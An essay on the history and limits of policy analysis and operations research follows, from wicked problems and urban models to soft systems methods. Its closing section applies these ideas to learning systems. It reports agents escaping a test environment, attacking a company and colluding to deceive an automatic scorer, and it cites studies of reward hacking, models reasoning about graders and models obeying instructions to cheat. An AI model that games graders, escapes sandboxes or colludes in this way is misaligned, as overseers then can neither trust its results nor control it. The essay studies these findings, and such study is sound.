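In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), which a Senate subcommittee reprinted, Wildavsky argued that nobody knew how to do program budgeting for an entire civilian agency. The Pentagon had drawn on years of work at RAND, but most other departments had nothing similar. Johnson's order made them describe all their activities in tables every year, so their few analysts spent much of their time on programs that nobody was thinking of changing. Wildavsky wanted to separate analysis from the annual budget and use it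 on a few decisions where officials wanted help.

The disease study supports him, since a few people could have done it without any government-wide system. A 1969 review of 16 agencies by Edwin Harper, Fred Kramer and Andrew Rouse also supports him. It found that most of the agencies planned and budgeted much as they had before. On this view, social policy needed better-chosen analysis and less paperwork. Two other professors at Berkeley, where Wildavsky taught, thought the problem was more fundamental.

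### Rittel and Webber's ten properties

Horst Rittel taught design and Melvin Webber taught city planning. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they called chess problems and mathematical equations "tame", because everyone can agree on what the problem is and whether somebody has solved it. A *wicked problem* is a social problem with no agreed definition, no stopping point and no test of a solution. Rittel and Webber did not mean that such problems were morally evil, only that they were tricky and tended to fight back. They listed ten properties, which amount to three claims:

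| Claim | Properties |
|---|---|
| There is no neutral definition | No final statement of the problem; no complete list of possible solutions; every problem is a symptom of another; the chosen explanation determines the remedy |
| There is no test or stopping point | No rule for when to stop; solutions are better or worse, not true or false; no immediate or final test |
| There is no free trial | Every attempt leaves lasting effects; every problem is essentially unique; the planner has "no right to be wrong" |

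"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" uses street crime as an example of a wicked problem. People explain it by too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity, and each explanation points to a different remedy. An analyst who sets out to find the best patrol schedule has therefore already favored policing as the remedy. The amount of crime is also open to dispute. A survey for a presidential commission in the mid-1960s found nearly twice as many violent crimes as the police had recorded, so a police force that wins victims' trust may see its crime figures rise because more victims report crimes.

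A city never finishes dealing with crime. It stops adding police when the money or the voters' patience runs out, and it cannot calculate how many are enough. If aggressive street searches reduce robberies but humiliate thousands of innocent men, a shopkeeper and a man whom the police have searched ten times may accept the same figures and still disagree about whether the policy worked. The policy's effects also continue for decades, for instance in the lives of prisoners' children.

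A social policy can't be replayed like a game of chess. If a state doubles its prison sentences and the policy fails, it can't give the prisoners back those years, and what it learns may not apply to another city or decade. Rittel and Webber added that planners are responsible for what they do to people, whereas nobody blames a scientist for proposing a hypothesis that turns out to be false.

The first claim combines two kinds of disagreement. People may disagree about what causes crime, and research can at least narrow down the possible causes. They may also disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety, which is not a question research can decide. The wartime convoy analysts faced plenty of the first kind of disagreement and little of the second.

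### Hoos on the market for studies

The sociologist Ida Hoos had made a very similar argument at a computing conference five years earlier. *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems* (Hoos, 1968) argues that social systems defy definition, that nobody ever "solves" health or transportation, and that no solution is true or false. A welfare system, for example, looks very different to an administrator and to someone living on its payments. The similarity is weaker confirmation of Rittel and Webber than it seems, because Hoos also worked at Berkeley, where people had been discussing wicked problems since at least 1967.

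Hoos's more original contribution was to ask who ordered the studies and what happened to them, and she concluded that "the objective is not to do better, but to do more." California had hired aerospace companies for four studies of public problems. By her account, Governor Edmund G. Brown expected cuts in defense work and wanted to find the industry new business, as well as to improve the government and his own image. The companies had a strong incentive to recommend further studies. The outside experts whom agencies hired to check the work usually belonged to the same profession and advised spending more. Officials who had paid for a study could not risk calling it a failure, and outsiders usually could not get a copy of the final report.

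If Hoos was right, poor results would have continued even on tame problems, because nobody was checking the studies. A government can fix this by publishing its studies and paying someone independent to find out whether the forecasts came true. But her 1968 talk relies mostly on her own observations and doesn't examine each of the four California studies. She covered many more in her 1972 book *Systems Analysis in Public Policy*, including work on health, education, welfare, crime and government databanks. Graham Mathieson, a defense analyst who admires the book's closing chapter, *Futurology and the future of systems analysis*, finds its second half "rather too polemical, even vitriolic in tone" and notes that the references disappear as the anger grows.

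### Lee's seven faults

Douglass Lee, a planner, criticized something more specific. During the 1960s planning agencies had paid for computer models of whole metropolitan areas, intended to forecast where people would live, work and travel. In *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973), he concluded that the models had achieved none of their stated goals, and he gave seven reasons:

| Fault | What Lee meant |
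|---|---|
| Hypercomprehensiveness | Trying to represent too much, for too many purposes, in one model |
| Grossness | Results too coarse for the decisions planners had to make |
| Hungriness | An enormous appetite for data |
| Wrongheadedness | Equations that did not behave as the modelers believed |
| Complicatedness | So many interacting parts that nobody could trace an error |
| Mechanicalness | Results distorted by rounding and by the computer's step-by-step procedure |
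| Expensiveness | Costs out of proportion to the use anyone made of the results |

Fixing some of these faults makes others worse. Suppose a model divides a region of three million people into 200 zones and estimates the trips between every pair of zones, in each direction, and within each zone. This requires 200 × 200 = 40,000 figures, but the zones, with an average of 15,000 people each, are still too coarse to show what will happen to a particular neighborhood. Dividing each zone into ten fixes the grossness but raises the number of figures to four million.

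Complicated models also accumulate errors. If a forecast multiplies ten estimates and each is 10 percent too high, the forecast is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the true value. Independent errors partly cancel, but a typical error of 10 percent in each estimate still produces a typical error of about 32 percent in the forecast. Adding an eleventh factor helps only if it removes more error than it adds. *Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2022) makes a similar case against ever more detailed models and adds that modelers become attached to what they have built.

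Lee still saw a use for models, and advised planners to begin with a particular question and choose the simplest model that could answer it. His objections are therefore easier to test than Rittel and Webber's, and computers have since overcome some of them. In *Integrated urban modeling*, Eric Miller (2018), who builds urban models himself, cites a 2013 review that counted about 200 such systems developed over 40 years, with 20 to 40 in active use. He considers them practical, "Lee's criticisms notwithstanding", but thinks the field is stagnating and calls the failure to validate models a chronic weakness.

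Complicatedness also remains a problem. *Trends in integrated land-use/transport modeling* (Moeckel, Llorca et al., 2018) reports that Atlanta's model took five days to run, and that a few ambitious models became so complex that they never fully worked. Five-day runs limit how many assumptions a planner can test.

### How a boundary decides the advice

Jay Forrester, a computer pioneer who taught management at MIT, collected few data for *Urban Dynamics* (1969) and relied mainly on the experience of people who knew cities, including a former mayor of Boston. His model simulated an imaginary city over 250 years, with three classes of people, three kinds of housing and three kinds of business. In the model, building low-cost housing made the city poorer in the long run, because the houses occupied land that businesses needed and attracted more people than the city had jobs for. Forrester recommended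 demolishing 5 percent of the slum housing each year and encouraging new businesses.

In Forrester's model, people could move in and out of the city, but their movements never changed the world outside, which he treated as limitless. Suppose a city has 4,000 families, 1,000 of them poor, and its suburbs have 10,000, also including 1,000 poor ones. If the city demolishes some slums and 400 poor families move to the suburbs, the model would include the fall in the number of poor families in the city but not the rise in the suburbs.

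| Share of families who are poor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| City | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Suburbs | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| City and suburbs together | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Demolition is a success if the model's boundary is the city limits, but across the whole region it has lifted nobody out of poverty, and 400 families have lost their homes. Modeling the city more precisely would not reveal this. The computer model illustrates Rittel and Webber's first claim, because whoever draws its boundary decides whose troubles count as part of the problem.

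Forrester could partly answer the objection that his simulated city improved only by sending poor people away, because new businesses also helped more of the underemployed into better jobs. A mayor, who answers to the people inside the city limits, also has an excuse for ignoring the families who leave, but a federal official deciding whether to pay for demolition in fifty cities does not, since those families may arrive in another city.

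The physicist Leo Kadanoff, who assessed the model early in his career, looked back on large simulations in *Innovations in Statistical Physics* (2014) and called partially calibrated models "a form of argumentation". This seems a fair description of *Urban Dynamics*, which showed clearly how subsidized housing might backfire but could not establish that it did. *Large-Scale Urban Modeling*, a 1979 article, defended the correct use of Forrester's method and called urban models useful if they covered only one sector of the city.

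### Doubts about wickedness

In *Problematizing 'Wickedness'*, Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe (2019) reject the division into wicked and tame problems. They argue that Rittel and Webber had too neat a picture of science, since scientists also dispute what the question is. They see the difference between problems as one of degree, which depends partly on how far apart the people involved are. B. Guy Peters and Matthew Tarpey reached a compatible result the same year when they asked policy experts to rate well-known problems against the original definition and found that few met it fully.

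The label "wicked" can also excuse failure, because an official who calls homelessness wicked has explained in advance why his program will not end it. Catrien Termeer and Art Dewulf, who study public administration, point out that judging a program by whether it solves a problem completely makes partial progress look like failure. They recommend finding "small wins" and building on them. A city can halve its infant deaths even if, as Hoos said, nobody will ever "solve" health.

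Measurement helped reduce lead poisoning, a problem that had seemed to have most of the ten properties. In the early 1970s people blamed peeling paint, negligent landlords, careless parents, factories or car exhaust, and each explanation implied that a different party should pay. Hoos had mentioned unsafe air as a problem that would remain after the analysts had spent their money. A national health survey that tested people's blood between 1976 and 1980 found that the average lead level fell by 37 percent, closely following the decline in lead used in gasoline. Federal officials had been considering looser limits on leaded gasoline, but they tightened them instead, and in 1985 they ordered a further cut of about 90 percent in the lead it could contain.

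In the late 1970s, 88 percent of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. By the early 1990s, only about 4 percent did. Manufacturers had also stopped using lead solder in food cans, so removing lead from gasoline doesn't explain the whole decline. Rittel and Webber could reply that lead had always been a tame problem, with one dominant source and a reliable blood test. But nobody could be sure of this until somebody had taken the measurements, so a problem may look wicked partly because people don't yet know enough about it.

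Rittel and Webber were too quick to rule out trials even for crime, which is a harder case. In October 1972, some months before their article appeared, the police in Kansas City, Missouri, began an experiment on 15 patrol beats. For a year they stopped routine patrols in five beats, kept them the same in five, and at least doubled them in five. They found no significant difference in crime or in residents' fear of it, although 15 beats were too few to detect a small effect.

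In the late 1980s, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd tried a narrower approach in Minneapolis. They chose 110 small, high-crime clusters of addresses and randomly assigned half of them to receive more police patrols. Calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent compared with the other half. Crime might have moved to nearby streets, an example of Forrester's boundary problem, so later researchers also measured the surrounding area. They usually found no such shift, and often found a small improvement there too.

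These trials answered only the researchers' question and could not determine how many police stops a neighborhood should have to tolerate for 10 percent fewer calls, or whether the city should have spent the money on jobs. Better evidence narrows the dispute over causes without resolving the dispute over values. Brian Head's *Wicked Problems in Public Policy* (2022) likewise treats conflicting values as a main reason some problems resist technical solutions.

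The claim that a policy can't be tried without lasting consequences is much truer of some policies than others. A police department can change its patrols on 55 street corners and change them back next year. San Francisco could not do that with the Embarcadero Freeway, a double-decked road along its waterfront that opened in 1959 and that many residents soon hated. In 1986 voters refused to tear it down, partly because they feared traffic jams. An earthquake closed it three years later, and the permanent gridlock people had feared did not follow. The city began demolishing it in 1991, over the protests of Chinatown merchants who had lost customers when it closed.

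## The dispute over operations research in the 1970s and soft systems methods

Hoos, Rittel and Webber criticized systems analysis mostly from outside the profession. Operations researchers also disagreed among themselves, and their dispute became public in 1969, when President Nixon wanted the Senate to fund Safeguard, a missile system meant to protect American missile silos by shooting down Soviet warheads. The plan survived a Senate vote by 51 to 50.

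Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's study of bomber bases, supported Safeguard. He calculated that a Soviet surprise attack in the mid-1970s could leave only 5 percent of America's land-based missiles intact. George Rathjens, an MIT professor who opposed the system, put the figure at 25 percent. Doty wrote in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972) that the calculation needed only high-school mathematics, and that the two men would have agreed if they had made the same assumptions.

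In a simplified version, the Soviets aim 500 missiles with three warheads each at 1,000 silos, and a fifth of the missiles fail. If the Soviets assign every warhead in advance, they aim two warheads at half the silos and one at the other half. If they can replace failed missiles during the attack, every silo gets at least one working warhead. The table gives the share of silos that survive.

| Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | Soviets replace failed missiles | Soviets do not |
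|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 15% |
| 80% | 17% | 24% |

Wohlstetter assumed the 95 percent and the replacements. Rathjens replied that he knew of no evidence that the Soviets used such a technique, and calculation could not settle whether they did.

The two sides were also answering different questions, as supporters argued mainly that the silos were in danger and opponents that Safeguard would not protect them. Doty, who sympathized with the opponents, pointed out that Safeguard would help most against an attack by about 500 missiles, because a much smaller attack would leave plenty of silos standing anyway and a larger one would overwhelm the defense. In *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters, the analyst Douglas Brooks complained that everyone had chosen the wrong measure, because the United States wanted to be able to retaliate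 and also had submarines and bombers for that.

### The 1971 guidelines

Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to investigate his opponents' conduct. In September 1971 the society published professional guidelines and a long critique of the Senate testimony. The critique mostly found fault with Safeguard's opponents.

Under the guidelines, analysts were to state their key assumptions and what a study left out, and to check how far the answer changed when the assumptions did. Brooks and many others praised the guidelines. But five of the society's 12 council members objected to judging individuals, and none of the six people the critique faulted belonged to the society. Among the experts Doty knew, all but one of those who supported Safeguard liked the report, and all who opposed Safeguard criticized it.

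One of the ORSA guidelines was to give results only to the part of the organization that had paid for the study, unless that part agreed to a wider audience. This protects a client's secrets but also lets the client suppress a study it dislikes, which was one of Hoos's complaints. *Reflections on the ORSA Guidelines* objected that an analyst could follow the guidelines and still behave inhumanely.

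A 1973 report on computer simulation by Congress's auditors at the GAO showed why the advice about assumptions was needed. Of the Defense Department models they surveyed, 81 percent relied on data of "considerable uncertainty". Analysts had not tested 49 percent of the models for sensitivity to their inputs, and no independent professionals had reviewed 45 percent. The auditors also described two studies of competing missiles, one by the Navy and one by a contractor that had helped build the rival weapon. The studies used the same basic data and similar methods but reached opposite conclusions because they assumed different targets, defenses and tactics. The auditors wanted the department to adopt the society's reporting rules, but it replied that its existing directives were adequate.

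Doty thought the problem was more fundamental than poor reporting, because analysts of nuclear war had to use assumptions where wartime researchers had used combat records. Better disclosure would have let the senators see this, but not determine whose assumptions were right.

### Ackoff's attack

In 1978 Russell Ackoff told a British conference that operations research had failed, and he published the argument in two papers the next year. He was harder to dismiss than an outside critic because he had helped to found one of the first university groups in the field and to write its first textbook. In 1956 he had also been president of the society that later issued the guidelines.

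In *The future of operational research is past*, Ackoff (1979) objected to the field's pursuit of optimal solutions. Ackoff and Sasieni (1968) had already warned in *Fundamentals of Operations Research* that the best solution to a model is never exactly the best in reality, and that solutions need adjusting as conditions change. By 1979, Ackoff thought analysts rarely made these adjustments. Suppose an optimized delivery plan costs $100 a day when new, and a rougher but more flexible plan costs $110. If changes in demand raise the daily cost of the optimized plan by $2 each month and that of the flexible plan by 50 cents, the optimized plan becomes more expensive after about seven months.

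Ackoff also argued that managers face *messes*, his term for systems of changing problems that affect one another, and never the separate, well-defined problems found in textbooks. "Managers do not solve problems, they manage messes," he wrote. For example, a company that closes warehouses to save rent may then need more trucks, deliver later and lose customers. An analyst who finds the ideal number of warehouses has solved a problem that somebody chose to isolate from the mess, and that choice may have mattered more than the solution. Ackoff's idea is close to that of a wicked problem.

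He explained all this by saying that the field had begun to choose problems to suit its techniques. In a passage reproduced in McGee's Musings (2003), he wrote that by the mid-1960s most American courses in operations research were taught by people who had never practiced it. Their students learned mathematical models and algorithms, and people came to identify the field with these instead of with helping managers work out what was wrong. *The Future of Operational Research is Past* also criticizes the field's pursuit of objectivity. An analyst who accepts the client's objective without question is still taking a side when other people want something else.

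Ackoff's second paper proposed a replacement in which everyone with a stake in an organization would design the system they would put in its place today if they were free to, and then look for ways to get as close to it as possible. Ramage and Shipp (2020), in *Russell Ackoff*, trace this idea partly to his work in Mantua, a poor Black neighborhood of Philadelphia, where from 1968 residents used his university's staff and resources to make their own plans. His best-known corporate client, the brewer Anheuser-Busch, raised its share of American beer sales from 7 to 41 percent during the more than 30 years he advised it, but nobody can tell how much of that gain was due to him.

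### The mathematicians' reply

Ackoff declared American operations research "dead even though it has yet to be buried". *The Last Mohicans of OR*, a response from the same year, took this as a serious challenge to the whole field. Theoreticians in the profession were less receptive and began to criticize him openly and harshly, according to a magazine column from INFORMS (2010), the American society's successor. The column suggests that this criticism brought him more consulting work.

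Airlines, delivery companies and factories went on to use far more mathematical optimization than they had in 1979, which is good evidence that the field was not dead. Airlines, for example, use it to decide how many discount seats to sell. If a discount ticket costs $100 and a full-fare ticket $300, the airline should hold a seat back whenever the chance of selling it later at full fare is more than one in three. American Airlines built a system to make such decisions and to control overbooking. In 1992 Barry Smith and two colleagues at the company estimated that the system had brought in $1.4 billion over three years.

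That figure comes from people with an interest in the system's success, but even a fraction of it would be a large return. The case also weakens Ackoff's argument about decay, because the airline could recalculate as bookings came in. In the delivery example, a company that found a new optimum every month would pay an average of about $101 a day. Computers made routine recalculation practical.

Seat pricing is unusually well suited to optimization, though. It recurs on thousands of flights, the airline soon learns how each one turned out, and everyone in the company agrees that more revenue is better. The airline could not use such a calculation to decide how to treat its pilots or which towns should keep their service. *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems*, a 1980 article, conceded that operations researchers knew about messes but kept inserting optimizing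 models into them. Ackoff was wrong about the death of mathematical operations research but largely right about what it left out. According to Ramage and Shipp, he strongly influenced the development of "soft" methods in Britain, while academics in the United States mostly ignored him.

### Soft systems methodology in an emergency department

*Soft systems methods* are structured ways for people who disagree to work out what the problem is before anyone optimizes. The best known is the *soft systems methodology* that Peter Checkland, a former manager in the chemical industry, developed at Lancaster University starting in the 1970s.

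Suppose that one doctor in a hospital emergency department has three patients waiting. One is seriously ill and needs an hour, and the other two have minor complaints that take ten minutes each. If the doctor treats the minor cases first, the three wait 0, 10 and 20 minutes, an average of 10. If the doctor treats the sickest patient first, they wait 0, 60 and 70 minutes, an average of about 43. Software set to minimize the average wait would leave the sickest patient until last. The staff therefore have to decide what the department is for before they choose a measure.

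Augustsson, Churruca and Braithwaite (2020), in *Change and improvement 50 years in the making*, describe the method's later form as four activities. In the first, people find out about the situation and draw a *rich picture* of it, a sketch of who is involved, how they depend on one another and what worries them. The picture of this hospital might show ambulances queuing outside, patients on trolleys because the wards are full, parents who cannot find a family doctor in the evening, and a director who has promised the government shorter waits.

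Next, the group writes down rival purposes, each in the form "do P, by means of Q, in order to achieve R", and lists the activities the department would need if that were its real purpose. These models are meant to start an argument, not to serve as plans for a new department. The group then compares them with what actually happens.

| Possible purpose | Activities it requires | What the comparison might reveal |
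|---|---|---|
| Treat people in immediate danger, by sorting patients on arrival, in order to prevent deaths | Assess everyone quickly; keep a resuscitation room free | Patients waiting for a ward bed often fill the room |
| Treat anyone who comes, by staying open at all hours, in order to help people who have no doctor | Treat minor illness; arrange follow-up care | Nobody arranges follow-up care |
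| Decide who needs a hospital bed, by testing and observing patients, in order to protect space on the wards | Get test results quickly; have a senior doctor decide | Results arrive after the senior doctor has gone home |

In the debate that follows, people look for changes that make sense given the models and that the staff and managers will accept. They don't have to agree on a single purpose. The surgeon and the community nurse might both support an evening clinic next to the emergency room for minor complaints, with its own waiting times, but for different reasons. Checkland called this an *accommodation*. The hospital then tries the change, and what it learns starts another round.

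Other British researchers developed related methods. In *strategic choice*, a group maps how its decisions depend on one another and on what it doesn't know, then chooses which to make now and which to leave open. In *cognitive mapping*, an analyst interviews people separately, draws each person's ideas as a network of causes and consequences, and merges the maps for the group to discuss.

### Do these methods improve decisions?

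The evidence that soft systems methodology works in health care is weak. Augustsson and colleagues found 49 studies of its use there, published between 1986 and 2019, of which 43 were case studies and only two had an experimental design. Researchers usually used the method to understand a problem and suggest improvements, and less often made the improvements or checked the results. The three reviewers could not say how effective the method was, although they had recommended it a year earlier in *Re-energising the way we manage change in healthcare* (Augustsson, Churruca and Braithwaite, 2019).

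A case study can show that doctors and managers reached an agreement, but not what they would have decided in an ordinary meeting. Hospitals that fail to reach agreement may also be less likely to publish. Researchers could test the method better by offering it to a randomly chosen half of 40 emergency departments and comparing all 40 a year later, much as Bloom's team did with the Indian textile plants. They would need to choose several outcomes to measure in advance, such as deaths, waiting times and return visits, because departments that settled on different purposes would improve in different ways.

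Some researchers now combine soft and mathematical methods. *A mixed methods approach for the identification and assessment of workforce innovations* describes a study of home health care in London. The team spent 26 months in discussions, workshops and observation to define the problem and identify possible changes, then used quantitative models to estimate how much the changes might achieve. This approach is slow, but it answers part of Ackoff's complaint because the modelling came after the discussions.

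### Discussion among unequals

In 1982 the management scholar Michael Jackson argued that soft methods depend on open debate, which organizations with large differences in power rarely allow. A nurse, for example, may not contradict the hospital's director in a meeting the director chairs, and the discussion may then make the director's plan appear to have general consent. Critics had made a broader charge against operations research as a whole. Ormerod and Ulrich, in *Operational research and ethics*, cite several who thought it served the rich organizations that could afford it, or supported managers against everyone else.

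Checkland's later versions of the method include a study of the politics of a situation. A standard checklist also covers who would benefit or suffer from a change and who has the power to stop it. Heyrani, Maleki and colleagues (2012), in *Clinical governance implementation in a selected teaching emergency department*, planned about 40 confidential interviews with patients and nurses as well as executives at a Tehran hospital before any debate. The philosopher Werner Ulrich went further and proposed questions that people affected by a plan can use to challenge it, such as whose interests it serves and who has no say in it.

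These answers help less with the problem of power than with the problem of silence, because a director who has heard every objection can still refuse to change anything. Ackoff's work in Mantua is a stronger reply because the residents set the agenda and decided how to use the researchers. Jackson's objection also applies to ordinary optimization, where the sponsor usually chooses the objective without debate.

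### Whose purposes the optimizer serves

Gonçalves, Cruz and Attux (2026), in *Development of a Bio-Inspired Routing Algorithm According to Values of Solidarity*, let workers choose the objective of their routing software. They designed it with Señoritas Courier, a bicycle delivery cooperative of women and trans people in São Paulo. The standard routing problem is to make all deliveries over the shortest total distance. The cooperative rejected the resulting routes because they did not account for how far each rider could travel or how much each could carry. The routes also divided the work unevenly, and therefore the pay, because the cooperative pays by distance.

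The software starts with several ways of dividing the deliveries among riders and scores each one. It keeps the best, combines it with others, makes small random changes and repeats. The score is the total distance, plus a penalty for each limit a plan breaks, plus a penalty that grows with the difference between riders' routes. Lower scores are better. Gonçalves and colleagues ran three versions 1,000 times each on a real job with two riders and nine addresses. In the table, the gap between riders is twice the standard deviation they report.

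| What the score includes | Total distance | Plans that broke a limit | Average gap between the two riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 62.1 km | 41% | 15.8 km |
| Distance and riders' limits | 68.7 km | 0% | 4.8 km |
| Distance, limits and equal routes | 72.7 km | 0% | 1.6 km |

The fairest plans were 17 percent longer than the shortest ones. Most of the extra distance came from respecting the riders' physical limits, which any usable plan would have to do. Equalizing the routes after that added only 4 kilometers, or about 6 percent. The software took seconds to do planning that had taken the members one or two working days.

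The test was so small that a computer could have checked all 512 ways to divide the nine deliveries between two riders, and the result is weak evidence of how the software would perform with a large fleet. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that operations research must be done differently, not merely applied to new problems. But their mathematics is fairly conventional, and a commercial delivery company could add the same penalties to its own software. The larger difference was that they kept adjusting the penalties until the cooperative's members, who would have to ride the extra kilometers, were satisfied with the routes.

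## What changes when a learning system does the optimizing

The couriers in São Paulo could see what their routing software was minimizing, and they had it changed when they disliked the routes. A learning system gets its rule from data or rewards, and often nobody can read that rule. Many recent systems use *large language models*, which learn from huge amounts of text. Some work as *agents*, which do tasks such as writing software with little supervision.

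The table compares these systems with the human analysts of the earlier waves.

| | Human analyst | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Options searched | Usually a few | Thousands or millions, including some that nobody proposed |
| Speed | Days to months per decision | Often seconds |
| Criterion | Usually written down | Often learned from examples or ratings |
| Refusal | Analysts, officers and clerks can object | Software often complies unless someone has trained or told it not to |
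| Effect on its own data | A slow loop that somebody may notice | A loop that can run without review |
| Errors | Partly different in each institution | The same wherever institutions use the same model |

Most of these are differences of degree. Paxson's team at RAND had compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs by 1950, and a computer was already scoring hamlets in 1969. But a small company can now afford to run searches every night that once took a research institute months.

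### More options and a larger overstatement

Developers train many language models by *reinforcement learning*. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, the model makes several attempts at a task, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Repeated many times, this amounts to a search that can find only behavior the reward function scores highly.

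As in the earlier example of choosing which stretch of coast to patrol, suppose that an option's score is its true value plus an independent error that varies as much as the value does. On average, half of any high score is then true value. Here value and error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Options searched | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
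|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Searching 1,000 options instead of ten is worthwhile because it doubles the value of the winner, but it also doubles the overstatement, from 1.1 to 2.3. A manager is right to pick the top option, but will be more disappointed with it the more options the software has tried.

This result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose that one option in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the scoring program add between 100 and 1,000 points, whatever the option is worth. A search of ten options will almost never include a flawed one, and the winner is worth about 1.1. A search of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one, which will then win, and the average value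 of the winner falls to about 0.8. With 10,000 options, a flawed one is almost certain to win, and the winner is worth no more on average than an option picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value's, raising the score required for acceptance eventually brings the average value of the accepted options back down to the average of all options. If the error is light-tailed and value has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted options keeps rising.

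Developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from the version they started with, hoping to limit the damage from a faulty reward. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can then raise its average score a great deal by behaving as it did before almost all the time and very occasionally producing something with an enormous score.

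This danger is so far theoretical. Kwa and colleagues examined two fairly small reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They also doubt that error and value are independent in practice. A developer can rule out this particular failure by capping the score, so that no single error can outweigh everything else.

### Speed and slow results

Fast decisions help when results come back quickly. Airline software can correct its forecasts as bookings arrive, while Coastal Command needed months to find out whether a new depth-charge setting sank more submarines. But software cannot make results arrive sooner. If results take 90 days, an analyst making ten decisions a day will make 900 before learning how the first turned out, while a system making 1,000 a day will make 90,000.

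Speed also makes supervision harder. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A person reading one message a minute, 40 hours a week, would need nearly seven months to read them all. Supervisors of such a system therefore need other software to do most of the reading.

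### A criterion that nobody wrote down

Air Force generals could see what Paxson had counted in his bomber study, so they noticed that he had left out the lives of the crews. A learned criterion is harder to inspect. To train a chatbot, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a *reward model* to predict those preferences. The reward model consists of a very large number of numerical settings, and no single setting shows what the model rewards or leaves out. Kwa and colleagues write that such a reward always contains some error, because the data are limited and the raters have biases.

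The chatbot may also learn something different from what the reward model was meant to teach. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning teaches models to work out what the grader will score highly, since this strategy succeeds under almost any reward. It cites earlier work that found o3, an OpenAI model, reasoned about the grader more often as training went on. This finding fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish that the model pursues a high score for its own sake.

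A written criterion can be obscure too. The hamlet computer followed explicit rules, but the planners who used its scores could not have explained how it calculated them. A learned criterion has an advantage, because people can often recognize good work that they can't define. Nobody has written a formula for a clear explanation, but thousands of readers' choices contain a lot of information about what makes an explanation clear.

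### Who can refuse

Ten men at Bethlehem refused to load pig iron at piece rates, and the molders at Watertown went on strike over being timed with a stopwatch. If software does the work, no worker is there to refuse. People may also ask a machine to do things they would not do themselves.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested both possibilities in 13 experiments. In the first, 597 people saw ten die rolls in private. They earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six cents. An honest person could expect about 35 cents, and someone who reported ten sixes got 60.

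The researchers randomly assigned people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. Some people who used a machine told it what to report for each possible roll. Others chose example reports to train it on, or set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
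| Gave the machine a rule for every roll | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, gave very similar figures. The dial let people profit from lies without having to tell one. A manager who tells software to maximize sales without asking how is in much the same position.

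Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models, and hired 975 people to act as the human agents. Humans and models nearly always followed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time and the other three models 98 percent. In a further experiment, agents had to declare income subject to a tax, which went to the Red Cross. The models followed about 60 percent of instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents followed only about 25 to 40 percent of the fully dishonest instructions, although refusing cost them money.

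People who wrote in ordinary language asked machines for no more cheating than they asked of humans in the die task, and for only slightly more in the tax task. The larger risks came from interfaces that let people set a vague goal and from the models' tendency to comply with requests to cheat. Adding a direct ban on misreporting die rolls to the user's own instructions reduced compliance the most. General reminders about honesty worked less well, which is a problem for companies that can't list every possible misdeed in advance.

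The stakes in these experiments were tiny, and the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. The comparison also makes people look somewhat more honest than they are when more is at stake. A person who refused to lie about a die roll lost a few cents, but an officer in Vietnam who refused to inflate a body count risked his career, and many officers inflated the counts.

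### Decisions that change the data

In Vietnam, bombing low-scoring hamlets lowered their next scores, which led to more bombing. Learning systems can get into similar loops when they learn from the results of their own decisions. For example, a bank that rejects every applicant from one neighborhood will never find out which of them would have repaid a loan, so no amount of retraining its lending software on its own records will correct the mistake.

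Another kind of loop forms through shared records. *Reward hacking* means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see what their teammates had submitted. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

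Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. After an AI reviewer turned a cheat down, 34 percent of agents still cheated. Agents also carried the habit over to a new problem with an empty record. There, the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A company that keeps rejected work in its shared files as a warning may therefore be giving its agents examples to copy.

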